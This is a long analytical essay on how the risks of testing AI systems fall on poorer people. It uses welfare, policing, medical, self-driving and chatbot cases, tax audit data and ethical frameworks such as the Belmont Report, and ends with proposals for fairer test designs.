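| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Welfare applicants | Only people who did not apply | The city, through savings | A city official | Applicants |
| Benefit checks, Britain | Universal Credit claimants | Only people who did not claim | The government, through savings | DWP; still running | Claimants |
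| Strategic Subject List, Chicago | 426 people, later 399,412, mostly because of arrests | Nobody | Police, who hoped to prevent shootings | Police, when grants ended | People on the list |
| PredPol, Los Angeles | Residents of flagged blocks, often in poorer and more Latino areas | Nobody | PredPol; residents, if crime fell | Police, to save money | Residents, by an unknown amount |
| WISeR, six US states | Medicare patients of all incomes | Patients who could travel or change plans | Contractors and Medicare | CMS or Congress; still running | Patients and doctors |
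| Babylon, London | Mostly young, healthy and possibly richer patients | All of them | Babylon and its patients | Babylon or the NHS | Its patients, and other GP practices |
| Babyl, Rwanda | Over 2 million users, many of them rural and poor | Users, often with few alternatives | Babylon; patients far from a doctor | Babylon, when its money ran out | Patients |
| Akido, United States | Homeless people, ride-share drivers and clinic patients | Patients, some with no other care | Akido; patients who would otherwise see no doctor | Akido; still running | Patients |
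| AI Consult, Nairobi | Patients, mostly in low- and middle-income areas | Patients in the second study | Clinicians, OpenAI and perhaps patients | Penda and the researchers | Patients, though reviewers traced no harm to the tool |
| Mammography, Sweden | Women of all incomes | All of them | Women with cancers found early; the health service | The researchers | Women with missed cancers or needless treatment |
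| Full Self-Driving, United States | Tesla buyers and other road users | Buyers only | Tesla and buyers | Tesla or NHTSA; still running | Drivers and bystanders |
| Uber's test car, Arizona | Road users | Nobody outside the car | Uber | Uber or the state | A pedestrian, who died |
| GPT-4o update | ChatGPT users | Users, but they did not know about the change | OpenAI | OpenAI, within days | Users who received harmful answers |

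In about half of these tests, the people exposed were mainly poor. The tests differed more clearly in whether people could refuse. Women in Sweden could decline the AI and still get screened, whereas welfare claimants in Amsterdam or Britain could avoid it only by giving up the benefit. Pedestrians near a Tesla could not refuse, but they could be rich or poor.

### Three claims about the burden on poorer people

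The claim that AI tests burden poor people can mean that they encounter more tests, that the systems make more errors about them, or that the same error costs them more. These effects multiply:

expected loss per person = chance of exposure × errors per exposed person × loss per error

Poor people can bear more risk than others even where they encounter fewer tests. If they were half as likely to encounter a test, but suffered 1.2 times as many errors per test and lost three times as much from each error, their expected loss would still be 1.8 times as high. If they were twice as likely to encounter a test, it would be 7.2 times as high.

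The welfare cases support the claim that poorer people are more exposed to these tests, because only people who claim benefits can be in a test on claimants. PredPol supports it less strongly. The broadest count, *Inescapable AI* by the advocacy group TechTonic Justice, estimates that AI helps decide some basic aspect of life for essentially all 92 million Americans with incomes below twice the poverty line. But it uses a broad definition of AI, counts systems in ordinary use as well as tests, and gives no comparable figure for richer people. Its total includes 30.6 million people whose private health insurers use AI to review treatment requests, and better-off customers of the same insurers face those reviews too.

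A study of American hospitals provides evidence against the claim that the risk fell mostly on poorer and marginal groups. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) analysed a 2024 survey of 2,174 hospitals. Those with the most patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, were less likely to be using generative AI, the kind that writes text.

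| Hospitals | Already using generative AI | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth with the largest share of Medicaid patients | 24.4% | 33.3% of the rest |
| Rural | 25.4% | 35.5% of urban hospitals |
| Independent | 16.3% | 38.5% of hospitals in larger groups |

These figures are two years old, and another quarter of hospitals planned to start within a year, so the gaps may have narrowed. ONC, the US health technology office, reported that 71% of hospitals already used older kinds of AI that predict patients' risks in 2024, but small, rural and government-owned hospitals were also less likely to use them.

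The most detailed evidence of more errors for poorer and marginal groups comes from credit scoring, although it is in routine use and not a pilot. *How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) found that a widely used American credit score predicted default 7% to 9% less well for low-income or minority mortgage applicants. Training a separate model for each group barely helped. About half of the gap came from differences in people's credit records, such as having few past loans. The problem can perpetuate itself, because a rejected applicant has no new loan to build a better record with.

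Hospitals that serve poorer patients may also check their AI less thoroughly. The University of Minnesota reports that 61% of hospitals evaluated their predictive models for accuracy and 44% for bias, and that hospitals with more money were more likely to run these checks. Hospitals with less money tended to buy ready-made products that may not suit local patients. Their patients could therefore encounter AI less often but suffer more errors when they do.

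Language models can recommend different care for the same illness depending on the patient's income. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* describes an experiment by Omar and colleagues, who gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that changed only the patient's social background. The models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients, and urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often for homeless patients. A poor patient could therefore get too little of one kind of care and too much of another. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* also found differences by income and insurance status in three Chinese models.

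Chatbots may also give worse answers to users with less education or weaker English. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found lower accuracy for both groups, and the largest drops for users who belonged to both. Developers have since replaced the models it tested, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

The cases provide little evidence for or against this second claim. Smart Check's errors varied by nationality and sex, but everyone it scored was applying for welfare, so the results cannot show how it would have treated richer people. CMS has not published WISeR's errors by income.

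The welfare cases most strongly support the claim that an error does more harm to a poorer person. A wrong debt of A$2,000 may use up part of one person's savings and leave another without food. The Department for Work and Pensions reports that Britain made 1.4 million Universal Credit advances worth £0.8 billion in 2024–25, or about £570 each. Someone wrongly refused an advance may have little else to live on. The claim is weaker for physical harm, since a car crash can kill someone of any income. Even so, a richer patient can more easily pay for a second opinion after a wrong diagnosis.

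### Why savings targets lead to poorer people

Tax audits offer a better test of this explanation than welfare checks, because a tax agency can investigate rich and poor alike. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022) uses data from the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), including about 71,900 taxpayers audited from 2010 to 2014 who were chosen at random rather than because the agency suspected them. These random audits showed that richer people were more likely to understate their tax, and that the largest amounts were in the top tenth of incomes. Yet after 2010 the IRS audited people earning roughly $6,700 to $26,000 at a higher rate than any richer tenth of the population.

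One reason is cost, since the IRS usually audits low earners by post, while auditing high earners may require an interview or a visit. This example uses invented figures.

| Invented figures | Postal audit of a low earner | In-person audit of a high earner |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to the agency | $100 | $5,000 |
| Tax recovered | $2,000 | $50,000 |
| Recovered per dollar spent | $20 | $10 |
| Recovered by 1,000 audits | $2 million | $50 million |

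An agency that wants the highest return on each dollar would choose the postal audits, but one that can carry out only 1,000 audits and wants the most money would choose the high earners. Black and colleagues found the same pattern when they tried different models on the real data. Maximising the return on spending put nearly all audits on lower-income taxpayers. With a fixed number of audits, predicting how much tax people had understated, rather than whether the amount exceeded $200, shifted audits towards the rich and raised more revenue.

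More flexible models predicted more accurately whether someone had understated their tax, but they moved even more audits onto low and middle earners. What the agency chose to predict therefore mattered more than how accurate the model was. These simulations do not prove why the IRS audited the people it did, but its budget cuts fit the explanation. Between 2010 and 2016, the overall audit rate halved, while the rate for people earning $1 million to $5 million fell from about 8% to 2.2%.

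Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has committed to gross savings of £14.6 billion from its work on fraud, error and debt by 2030–31, according to UK Parliament. UKAuthority reports that DWP planned to spend about £70 million on advanced analytics over three years and hoped to save about £6.1 billion, or £87 for every pound spent. Expected savings of that size give DWP a strong reason to try new tools on claimants.

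DWP has a reasonable defence. Its *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025) argues that the department cannot ignore fraud, and that demanding evidence from every claimant would add work for honest claimants. A welfare department can also test a welfare tool only on claimants. The government, rather than DWP, chooses between checking claimants and checking wealthy taxpayers, because it sets the budgets for both.

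### Other explanations for where tests happen

People who need a benefit cannot easily leave the system that handles their claims, and survey evidence suggests that many would prefer a different one. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan surveyed 3,249 people in the United States and Britain for *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*. In two of their three studies, people rated their preference between a public servant and a faster AI that wrongly rejected more claims, from 0 (definitely the public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Claimants averaged nearly 6 points lower than other people in both countries.

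The gap is modest, but non-claimants also overestimated how willing claimants were to accept AI, by 6.4 points in the United States and 4.2 in Britain. The error remained in Britain even though the researchers paid people for accurate guesses. Having claimed benefits before or knowing a claimant did not clearly improve people's guesses. Officials who ask the general public what claimants will tolerate could misjudge it. The survey did not measure whether AI systems are more likely to be tested on people who are unable to leave, but its results make it harder to argue that claimants use these systems because they like them.

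Detailed records on claimants make tests possible, but they do not fully explain who bears the risk. The IRS also holds data on rich taxpayers, yet it still audited low earners heavily. Lenders often have too little data on poor applicants, which makes their scores less accurate. Plentiful data can also be wrong. A British crackdown cut child benefit for 23,000 families because data falsely suggested that they had emigrated, according to Morning Star's *HMRC scheme that wrongly cut child benefits did not 'adequately consider' impact*. Citing the National Audit Office, the newspaper reports that the tax authority was short of experienced staff and had dropped a check against payroll tax records that might have caught such mistakes.

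The difficulty of complaining explains why a bad test continues better than it explains why one starts. Few people appealed during Robodebt's pilot, and officials could take that as reassurance. In Dong and colleagues' British study, telling people that claimants could ask for a review of a rejection did not significantly change their view of the AI. They may have doubted that a review would help, or cared more about getting the right decision the first time.

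The evidence on whether weak regulation attracts tests is mixed. Uber tested in Arizona, which had no safety-focused approval process, and Kenya's device regulator left AI Consult outside its authority. But Amsterdam and Sweden also hosted tests, under European rules. According to KFF, CMS chose the WISeR states for reasons that included geographic variety, how often patients used the treatments and ease of comparison. None of those reasons suggests that CMS sought poorer patients or weaker rules. Showing that weak rules attract tests would require comparing many places, including those that developers considered and rejected.

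### Evidence against the pattern

Publicised failures are a selected sample. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, uses examples from schools, farming, immigration, health care and government to argue that AI makes ordinary people's lives worse. Chosen examples can show how harm happens but not how often. Suppose 100 systems are tested on poor people and 100 on richer people, and ten tests in each group do serious harm. If journalists uncover eight of the failures among the poor and two among the rich, poor people will account for 80% of known scandals despite facing the same risk per test. Known scandals could also understate the harm to poor people, because those with little money or time may struggle to get a journalist's attention.

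Buyers of new consumer technology can be better off than the average person. Tesla's customers probably were, and Babylon's London patients may have been. They accepted some of the early risk and often got the early benefits. Bystanders and patients at other GP practices did not get the same choice.

Some tests in poor communities appear to have helped the people in them. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial of a maths tutor based on the language model Gemini, with 1,763 students in 12 government-supported schools in Sierra Leone. Google and its partner Fab AI randomly chose half of the classes in each school and year group to use the tutor. For eight weeks between October and December 2025, teachers in those classes used it in half of their maths lessons. Students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the teacher introduced each lesson and led a discussion afterwards.

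On tests that an outside company designed and ran, students in the tutor classes gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others, with a 95% range from 0.03 to 0.49. A gain of 0.26 would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Google estimates that it equals 1.2 to 1.7 years of typical progress in low- and middle-income countries. The true gain could be small, because the lower end of the range is close to zero.

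Stronger students gained most. The benefit rose by about 0.2 standard deviations for each additional standard deviation in a student's starting score. If that relationship is linear, a student one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, and a student one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06. The trial helped a poor community on average but widened the gap between its stronger and weaker students. Google acknowledges that educational technology often widens such gaps and says it wants to help weaker students more.

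The comparison classes had ordinary lessons, so the trial cannot separate the effect of Gemini from that of the devices and the new lesson structure. Google ran the study of its own product and updated the model partway through. But a national ethics committee approved the trial, and parents, teachers and students agreed to take part. So although the students lived in a much poorer country, they had protections that most welfare claimants in these tests lacked.

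### What data would settle the question

A public register of AI pilot projects could show whether tests fall mainly on poorer people, if it included harmless and abandoned tests as well as scandals. Each entry would need to list the number of people exposed, their incomes or the average income of their neighbourhoods, the errors in each income group, and the harm those errors caused. Researchers could then compare poor people's share of those exposed with their share of the population, and separately compare error rates and the resulting harm across income groups.

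Parts of such a register already exist. Britain's public record for the DWP advances model describes what the model does and names the team responsible. The AEA RCT Registry's *Rapid Evaluation of the Impact of Gemini Guided Learning* (2025) shows that the Sierra Leone researchers registered their trial in September 2025, before lessons with the tutor began. Registering a test in advance makes it harder for an operator to hide the test if it goes badly.

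The main gap in the evidence is income data. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI, found that developers seldom track results for different groups. One triage system was right for 78.5% of adults but only 67.1% of children, and its evaluation did not cover race or socioeconomic status.

The tests also have to be large enough to detect a difference between groups. If an AI system made errors about 5% of richer people and 6% of poorer people, researchers would need about 8,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it. Smart Check's pilot was far too small for that. WISeR may be large enough, since about 207,500 people in its six states received the targeted treatments in 2024, according to KFF.

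## Ethical arguments about who may be exposed to an untested system

Better income data could show who bears the risk of AI tests, but it would not settle who should. Doctors and philosophers have debated that question for decades with medical experiments in mind, where researchers can usually identify their subjects and ask for their consent. Their answers are harder to apply to AI tests that affect welfare claimants, who cannot easily refuse, or pedestrians, whom testers cannot ask.

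### The Belmont Report on choosing research subjects

In 1974 the US Congress created a commission to identify the ethical principles behind research on people. The commission's Belmont Report of April 1979 named three: respect for persons, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice (a fair distribution of the burdens and benefits of research). The full text appears in *Read the Belmont Report*, published by the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

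The Belmont Report cited past abuses in medical research. In the 19th and early 20th centuries, doctors experimented mostly on poor patients in hospital wards, while the improved treatments went mainly to private patients. Nazi doctors experimented on concentration camp prisoners. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers observed poor Black men with untreated syphilis and withheld an effective treatment long after it became generally available.

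The commission wanted researchers to check whether they were choosing certain groups, such as welfare patients and racial minorities, "simply because of their easy availability, their compromised position, or their manipulability". If a study is risky and offers its subjects no treatment, less burdened people should be asked first to take part, unless the study is directly about a condition that the more burdened group has. Publicly funded research should also not rely unduly on groups that are unlikely to benefit from it.

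Officials who test a fraud model on welfare claimants can appeal to that exception, since only claimants have claims to check, but the analogy with illness is weak. A patient in a trial for her own disease may one day need the drug, whereas an honest claimant does not need fraud detection, and most of the savings go to other people. Amsterdam could at least argue that a better model would spare applicants needless investigations, while Robodebt offered its recipients no comparable benefit.

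The commission also distinguished fairness within a study from fairness across society. An agency can treat all its claimants alike and still add to an unjust pattern if governments often test systems on claimants and seldom on wealthy taxpayers.

Applying these principles to a welfare pilot extends them beyond their original purpose. The commission wrote about biomedical and behavioural research, and in a footnote it declined to make policy on social experiments because their problems might differ substantially. It also held that a new procedure is not automatically research, but that radically new procedures should be formally studied early on.

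AI researchers who study people directly often don't report ethical review or consent. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to examine papers from two leading AI conferences between 2021 and 2023. Of those that collected new data from people, 26% reported an independent ethical review and 18% reported consent. Some researchers may have taken these steps without mentioning them, so the true shares could be higher.

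### When protection leaves people out

A rule that keeps vulnerable people out of tests can also harm them, as the commission recognised in the case of prisoners. Respecting prisoners seems to mean letting them volunteer, but prison conditions may pressure them into it.

Leaving a group out of an AI system's test can also harm that group later, because the system can fail on people who were absent from the test. Suppose a system makes errors on 2% of fluent speakers of a language and 10% of weaker speakers, who are a tenth of the population. An operator tests it on 1,000 fluent speakers, sees about 20 errors and approves it. When the system reaches a million people, it makes about 10,000 errors on weaker speakers. Including 100 weaker speakers in the test would have caused about ten errors among them, but that rate, five times the rate among fluent speakers, would probably have revealed the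 problem.

Including a group in a test does not always benefit it, though. McKee notes that developers collect images of people from racial minorities to make image recognition less biased, but that the improved systems can then be used to police those minorities. Whether a group should want to be included depends on how the operator will use the system once it works.

### Jonas's order of volunteers

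The philosopher Hans Jonas had proposed a stricter order in *Philosophical Reflections on Experimenting with Human Subjects* (1969). Jonas thought that an experiment uses a person as a means to an end, and that formal consent alone does not make this acceptable. The person also has to understand the purpose and share it. He therefore argued that researchers should volunteer first, followed by the people with the most knowledge, motivation and freedom to refuse. The most dependent people should come last, and sick people should take part only in research on their own illness. Jonas accepted that this would slow medical progress, which he considered an optional goal.

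*Beyond voluntary consent* (1993) defends part of this view, that nobody has a duty to volunteer except in a widespread medical emergency, but rejects giving priority to people who identify with the project.

Under Jonas's order, officials would try an AI system before claimants did, and engineers would try it before customers. This has a practical advantage, because people who must go first have a strong reason to look for faults. Tesla came fairly close to this order when it first released Full Self-Driving to employees and selected customers, but other road users were exposed from the first day.

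Testing a system first on the people who understand it best may miss its harms, because they may be the people it works for. Suppose Australia's Department of Human Services had first tried income averaging on its own permanent staff. Most of them presumably had steady pay, so the test would have found almost no false debts, and the department could have concluded that the method was safe for casual workers.

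Volunteers of this kind can find a broken portal or a confusing letter, but they are much less likely to reveal a fault that depends on a person being poor, ill or irregularly employed.

### Van de Poel's conditions for a social experiment

Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, treats the introduction of any technology with little operating experience as a social experiment, even if no one calls it one. His framework responds to a dilemma described by David Collingridge. Society can still change a technology while it is new, but does not yet know its effects. By the time the effects are clear, the technology may be too well established to change. Van de Poel proposes introducing the technology gradually, monitoring its effects and remaining able to stop.

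He drew up 16 conditions, starting from three codes for research on people. This table applies six of them to two of the welfare tests.

| Condition | Robodebt | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Other reasonable ways of learning about the risks come first | No. Old case files could have shown the main fault | Partly. The city ran a shadow test, but apparently not a second one after correcting the model |
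| The operator is able and willing to stop | Not for several years | Yes |
| The test grows in deliberate steps | No. It reached 100,000 cases before the pilot report was finished | Yes. The pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications |
| A democratically legitimate body approves it | Cabinet did, on misleading information | Officials decided, and the elected council learned of it late |
| The people exposed can influence it | No | They won some changes but could not veto it |
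| The people exposed can withdraw | No | Only by not claiming |

Other conditions require a fair distribution of hazards and benefits, and compensation for irreversible harm. Vulnerable people must either be excluded, get extra protection, or particularly benefit from the technology. This rule is more flexible than Jonas's order, and would allow a test on homeless patients if they had strong safeguards and stood to gain from it.

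Robodebt is easy to judge under the framework because it met only one condition in the table, democratic approval, and met that only in form. The framework is less helpful for Smart Check because the conditions have no weights and a stronger moral reason can override any of them. Van de Poel accepts this and offers the list as a basis for public debate, warning against using it as a checklist.

### Taylor's charge that populations have become laboratories

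In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Linnet Taylor doubts that today's experiments are responsible. She argues that society has been arranged to supply AI developers with human laboratories. Her examples include trials of biometric and payment systems in refugee camps, and mobile phone companies that offer their African customers to firms testing new financial products. She also criticises keeping software in "continual beta", which lets a company observe its users indefinitely.

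Taylor argues that regulation makes this worse by leaving individuals responsible for their own safety when they are the subjects of the experiment. Tesla's customers, who have to catch its software's mistakes, are a good example.

She goes too far when she says generative AI has no formal mechanism for considering harm. OpenAI ran its own safety checks before its GPT-4o update, although they missed the fault. Her broad use of "experiment" is also a problem. If every use of new software counts, the word no longer distinguishes a careful trial with a comparison group from a release that nobody is studying, and the unstudied release may put people in more danger.

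### Where consent stops working

The Belmont Report says that consent requires information, comprehension and freedom from pressure. It considers consent invalid if it is obtained by threatening to withdraw health services to which someone is entitled. By that standard, an applicant who can avoid an algorithm only by giving up welfare has not consented to it. Women in the Swedish trial could decline AI and still be screened.

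An agency cannot easily offer claimants the same choice, because if people could opt out of a fraud check without consequence, those committing fraud would be the first to do so. But a duty to have one's claim checked does not imply a duty to help test an unproven method. The agency could use its established method for anyone who declined the new one.

Social media companies often run A/B tests on users who have not consented and rarely know about the test, according to *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication*. The paper considers the risk usually minimal because most of these tests compare messages or formats. The Belmont commission would allow researchers to withhold information only if the study needed it, any undisclosed risk was minimal and participants were told the results where appropriate. A test of button colours could meet these conditions,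 but a test that changes how a chatbot answers suicidal users could not, because the risk is more than minimal.

Van de Poel gives three reasons individual consent cannot govern new technology in general. An operator may not be able to identify everyone at risk, one person's refusal could block something that benefits millions, and the information people would need may not exist yet. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger had suggested asking a group that represents the people affected, but Van de Poel points out that this leaves open whether the group must be unanimous. Amsterdam's Participation Council, which told the city to stop, was close to such a group.

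Van de Poel's substitute is approval by a democratic body. That can work for bystanders, who are a cross-section of the public. It protects claimants less well, because they are a minority of voters and other people tend to overestimate how willing claimants are to accept AI. Van de Poel recognises that a majority could tyrannise a minority, and he relies on his other conditions, such as the right to withdraw, to prevent this.

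### Hansson's fair exchange of risks

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, begins with a right not to be exposed to risk by other people and asks when something can override it. He reaches his answer by correcting a series of simpler rules.

Conventional risk analysis accepts a risk if the total benefits exceed the total expected harm. Hansson rejects this standard because it lets one person carry all the danger for someone else's gain. But requiring each risk to bring a net benefit to each person would be too strict. It would ban driving, because a pedestrian gains nothing from a particular stranger's car trip.

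People can, however, exchange risks. Two drivers endanger each other, but both gain from being allowed to drive. The exchange can also be indirect, as when you live near a factory whose products you never buy while someone elsewhere lives near the factory that supplies you. Hansson therefore considers a risk acceptable if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage.

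He adds that the system must be equitable. Otherwise it could give one class safe, comfortable lives and leave another with all the dangerous work, as long as the second class was slightly better off than it would be outside society.

This differs from adding up costs and benefits. Suppose a city tests a fraud model on 1,000 applicants. The city saves €200,000, and the model's errors cost the applicants €50,000 in total.

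| | Applicants, on average | Everyone else, in total |
|---|---|---|
| City keeps the savings | Lose €50 each | Gain €200,000 |
| City pays each applicant €60 | Gain €10 each | Gain €140,000 |

Both versions pass a conventional analysis because each produces a net gain of €150,000. Taken on its own, the first fails Hansson's test because applicants lose. The second makes applicants better off on average, but they receive only about 7% of the net gain, and it is doubtful whether that is a fair share. An individual applicant could also lose thousands even if applicants gain on average.

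A defender of the first version could answer that welfare is part of the system, and that an applicant who receives €14,000 a year still gains far more than they lose if the loss is €50. Hansson's rule does not settle how broadly to define the system, and he says it needs further specification. If the definition is broad enough, almost any burden on claimants could count as part of a system that benefits them. The requirement of equity limits this, but people will disagree about what is equitable.

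Respecting individuals can also lead to more deaths. Hansson imagines a gas leak in a factory. Sending in the only qualified repairman gives him a 90% chance of dying, while releasing the gas gives each of 10,000 neighbours a 0.1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 10 in the second. Hansson thinks a rational person could still refuse to send the repairman. Many people would think that fairness to one man does not justify about nine extra expected deaths.

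For bystanders, this approach has an advantage over consent, because a system that makes the roads safer can be fair to pedestrians who never agreed to it.

### The harm of not testing

Refusing to test a new system leaves people with the old one, which may be worse. In Penda Health's Nairobi clinics, roughly a third of visits without AI advice involved a diagnostic error. The Belmont commission made the same point about medicine, noting that research can reveal that an accepted practice is dangerous.

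Suppose an agency has to deal with 100,000 people. Its existing practice harms 50 in every 1,000, and the replacement is equally likely to harm 30 or 80.

| Invented choice | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|
| Keep the old practice | 5,000 |
| Switch everyone without a test | 5,500 |
| Test on 1,000 people, then use the better practice for the rest | 4,015 |

If the test gives the right answer, testing is clearly the best choice overall. It harms an average of five more of the first 1,000 people than the old practice would, and spares 990 of those who come after. That is a strong reason to test. The choice of the first 1,000 still matters, because they take the extra risk and nearly all the benefit goes to later people.

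The public may nevertheless object more to testing a change than to making it without a test. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. On a scale from 1 (very inappropriate) to 5 (very appropriate), participants gave 3.93 to printing it on doctors' badges and 4.35 to putting it on posters. They gave 2.74 to randomly assigning patients to one or the other to learn which worked better. Health professionals responded similarly.

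Meyer and colleagues conclude that people hold experiments to a stricter standard than untested decisions. About 18% of those who judged an experiment complained about missing consent or notice, compared with fewer than 1% of those who judged a policy imposed on everyone, even though nobody in either scenario had been asked for consent.

Some of their results have a simpler explanation. Each participant judged only one option, and the next table shows the share who found it inappropriate.

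| Subject | Policy A | Policy B | A and B added | Experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car design | 11.5% | 19.0% | 30.5% | 28.0% |
| Retirement plans | 19.4% | 19.4% | 38.8% | 36.8% |
| Poverty relief | 24.0% | 10.7% | 34.7% | 35.0% |
| Basic income | 20.6% | 18.9% | 39.5% | 21.9% |

It is consistent to dislike both policy A and an experiment that gives it to half the people. If different people dislike A and B, the number who object to the experiment could approach the combined number who object to A or B, and it never clearly exceeds that total here. This does not explain why the experiment also met more resistance when it compared two unnamed blood pressure drugs, since participants had no reason to prefer either.

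Other researchers dispute the finding. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) report in *Experimentation Aversion* that the effect disappeared in all seven scenarios they checked once they corrected a statistical problem. Mažar (2023) also challenged the finding in *Experiment aversion does not appear to generalize*. But Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) reply in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mažar's direct replication succeeded, and that the six altered versions gave mixed results that are hard to interpret. The reaction is probably real in some settings, but nobody has established how common it is.

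Even where this aversion to experiments is real, it does not discredit every objection to a pilot. Meyer and colleagues' argument applies when both options are acceptable and neither is known to be better. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council considered it unacceptable to score every applicant, which was one of the options.

### Where the positions agree and conflict

The Belmont commission, Jonas, van de Poel and Hansson would all reject choosing people because they are easy to reach. None of them thinks a benefit to society justifies the risk unless the person who bears it has some protection, so Robodebt would be unacceptable under any of their views.

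Jonas would test first on the educated and independent, which could rule out starting in clinics like Penda's, where many patients have little money. The Belmont commission and van de Poel would allow such a trial if it addresses those patients' own needs and they stand to gain. Their position is more convincing for AI, since a trial in a rich hospital could miss the faults that matter in a poor neighbourhood. Jonas's order still makes sense for the earliest checks, before anyone knows whether the software works.

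Jonas and Hansson disagree more fundamentally about whether a fair exchange can replace a person's consent. Jonas argues that it cannot, because the person must share the purpose of the test. Hansson argues that it can, because society would come to a standstill if everyone could veto the risks imposed on them. Swedish screening avoided this conflict because the people screened were likely to benefit and could opt out. Pedestrians cannot each be asked to consent, so testing around them can be justified only by collective approval and a fair exchange.

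Welfare pilots are harder to justify because the agency could often let people choose the established check but decides not to. Avoiding the trouble of running two systems is a weak reason to deny them that choice. If a test cannot work with volunteers, the agency owes the people it forces to take part more than it would owe volunteers, starting with quick correction of errors at its own expense.

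## Ways to design a test so that its risk is shared more fairly

An operator can reduce the number of people harmed, change who is exposed, or give the people exposed some control over the test. Few methods do all three, and some work against each other. For example, a hypothetical city has 100,000 residents, 20,000 of whom are poor, and wants to test an AI system on 3,000 residents. The system will harm 1% of the people it is tested on, and each person harmed will lose €500.

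### Choosing people or places at random

The city might test only poor residents because it already holds their records, or it could draw names from the whole population.

| | Only poor residents | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Poor residents tested | 3,000 | About 600 |
| Poor residents harmed | 30 | About 6 |
| Other residents harmed | 0 | About 24 |
| Risk for each poor resident | 0.15% | 0.03% |
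| Risk for each other resident | 0% | 0.03% |

The draw cuts a poor resident's risk by four-fifths, although the total number of people harmed stays the same. It also gives the city a comparison group, which makes the results more reliable. However, the city has to run the old and new systems side by side. *AI as an intervention* notes that randomised trials of medical AI are expensive.

Some systems, such as software that plans police patrols, work on whole areas, so the city has to choose places by lottery. Suppose it randomly picks one of ten equal districts, two of which are poor. Every district has the same chance of being picked, but all 30 harmed people will live in the one chosen, and there is a one-in-five chance that it will be a poor district. Testing in small parts of many districts spreads the harm more evenly but requires training more staff.

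Even if everyone faces the same risk, losing €500 hurts a poor resident more than a wealthier one. Full compensation would cost the city €15,000, or €5 per exposed person, which it could set aside before the test even if the law didn't require it. The money has to go to the people who were harmed, because giving €5 to everyone tested would cost the same and leave each of the 30 people harmed €495 short.

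A random draw does not help when a tool applies to only one group. If only the 20,000 poor residents claim welfare, a welfare fraud model can be tested only on them, and each still faces a risk of 0.15%. Fairness then depends on which tools the city builds. Four tests on claimants would raise each claimant's risk to about 0.6%. If two of the four tools instead checked the property taxes of the other 80,000 residents, each claimant's risk would fall to 0.3% and each other resident's would rise to about 0.08%.

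### Longer shadow tests

A shadow test puts nobody at risk, so it is the fairest way to learn anything it can reveal. A longer test covers more kinds of people. For example, a year-long shadow test of a welfare model would include seasonal workers both in and out of work, while a two-month test could miss one of those periods.

Shadow tests mostly require time and expertise. Kwong and colleagues write that a hospital needs enough patients, people who can assess the model, somewhere to store the data, and a clinical expert who can secure funding. Each hospital may also need its own test. McCradden, London and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in context*, call the lack of local evidence on performance, equity and safety a major gap in knowledge about medical AI. Hospitals with little money will struggle most to gather this evidence, so a rule requiring long shadow tests could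 leave their patients waiting for useful tools. Ready-made software like that of Campanella and colleagues could reduce the time and expertise needed.

A shadow test doesn't show how staff would respond to the system, and it also requires someone to check whether the system was right. In Amsterdam, experts could do this on paper. If the only way to check a flag is to search someone's home, the test is no longer a shadow test.

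### Starting with staff and volunteers

In its first test of a chatbot that answers questions about preparing patients for surgery, Singapore General Hospital involved staff without letting the AI affect patients. *Real-world Deployment and Evaluation of PErioperative AI CHatbot (PEACH)* (2024) describes how five nurses and five junior doctors made their decisions as usual, asking a senior doctor when necessary. They could put their questions to the chatbot only afterwards. Where they had consulted the senior doctor, they recorded whether the chatbot agreed.

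The burden of this design is some extra work for paid employees. But ten employees can ask only a limited number of questions, and they may miss faults that mainly affect poorer people.

Volunteers from the public can fill some of that gap, and unlike people chosen in a compulsory draw, they have agreed to take part. They may still differ from everyone else, for example by being more confident with computers. Paying them attracts a wider range of people, but €50 means most to someone with little money, so the risk could fall on poor residents again.

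### Keeping existing safeguards

*Three Principles for Testing Safety-Critical Robotics and AI In Public* (Millar and Heppner, 2023) proposes applying three principles from medical research to AI and robots that pose significant risks to people's physical or mental wellbeing.

- **Informed consent.** The operator tells people that they are part of an experiment, explains its purpose and foreseeable risks, and gives them a meaningful chance to opt out.
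- **Standard of care.** People keep the protection of existing safety measures while the operator tests something new.
- **Adverse event reporting.** The operator reports harms, so that the public can examine them and the test can stop if they pass an agreed level.

Millar and Heppner's example of missing consent is a Facebook experiment that changed how many positive and negative posts 689,003 people saw, to find out whether emotions spread between users. The researchers argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy. Millar and Heppner say that the usual licence agreements would not meet their standard.

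The standard-of-care principle would have barred Uber from switching off the emergency braking on its test car in Arizona. Uber said it did this to reduce the potential for erratic driving. The principle does have a drawback, since an old safeguard can interfere with the system being tested, although Uber later made the two work together.

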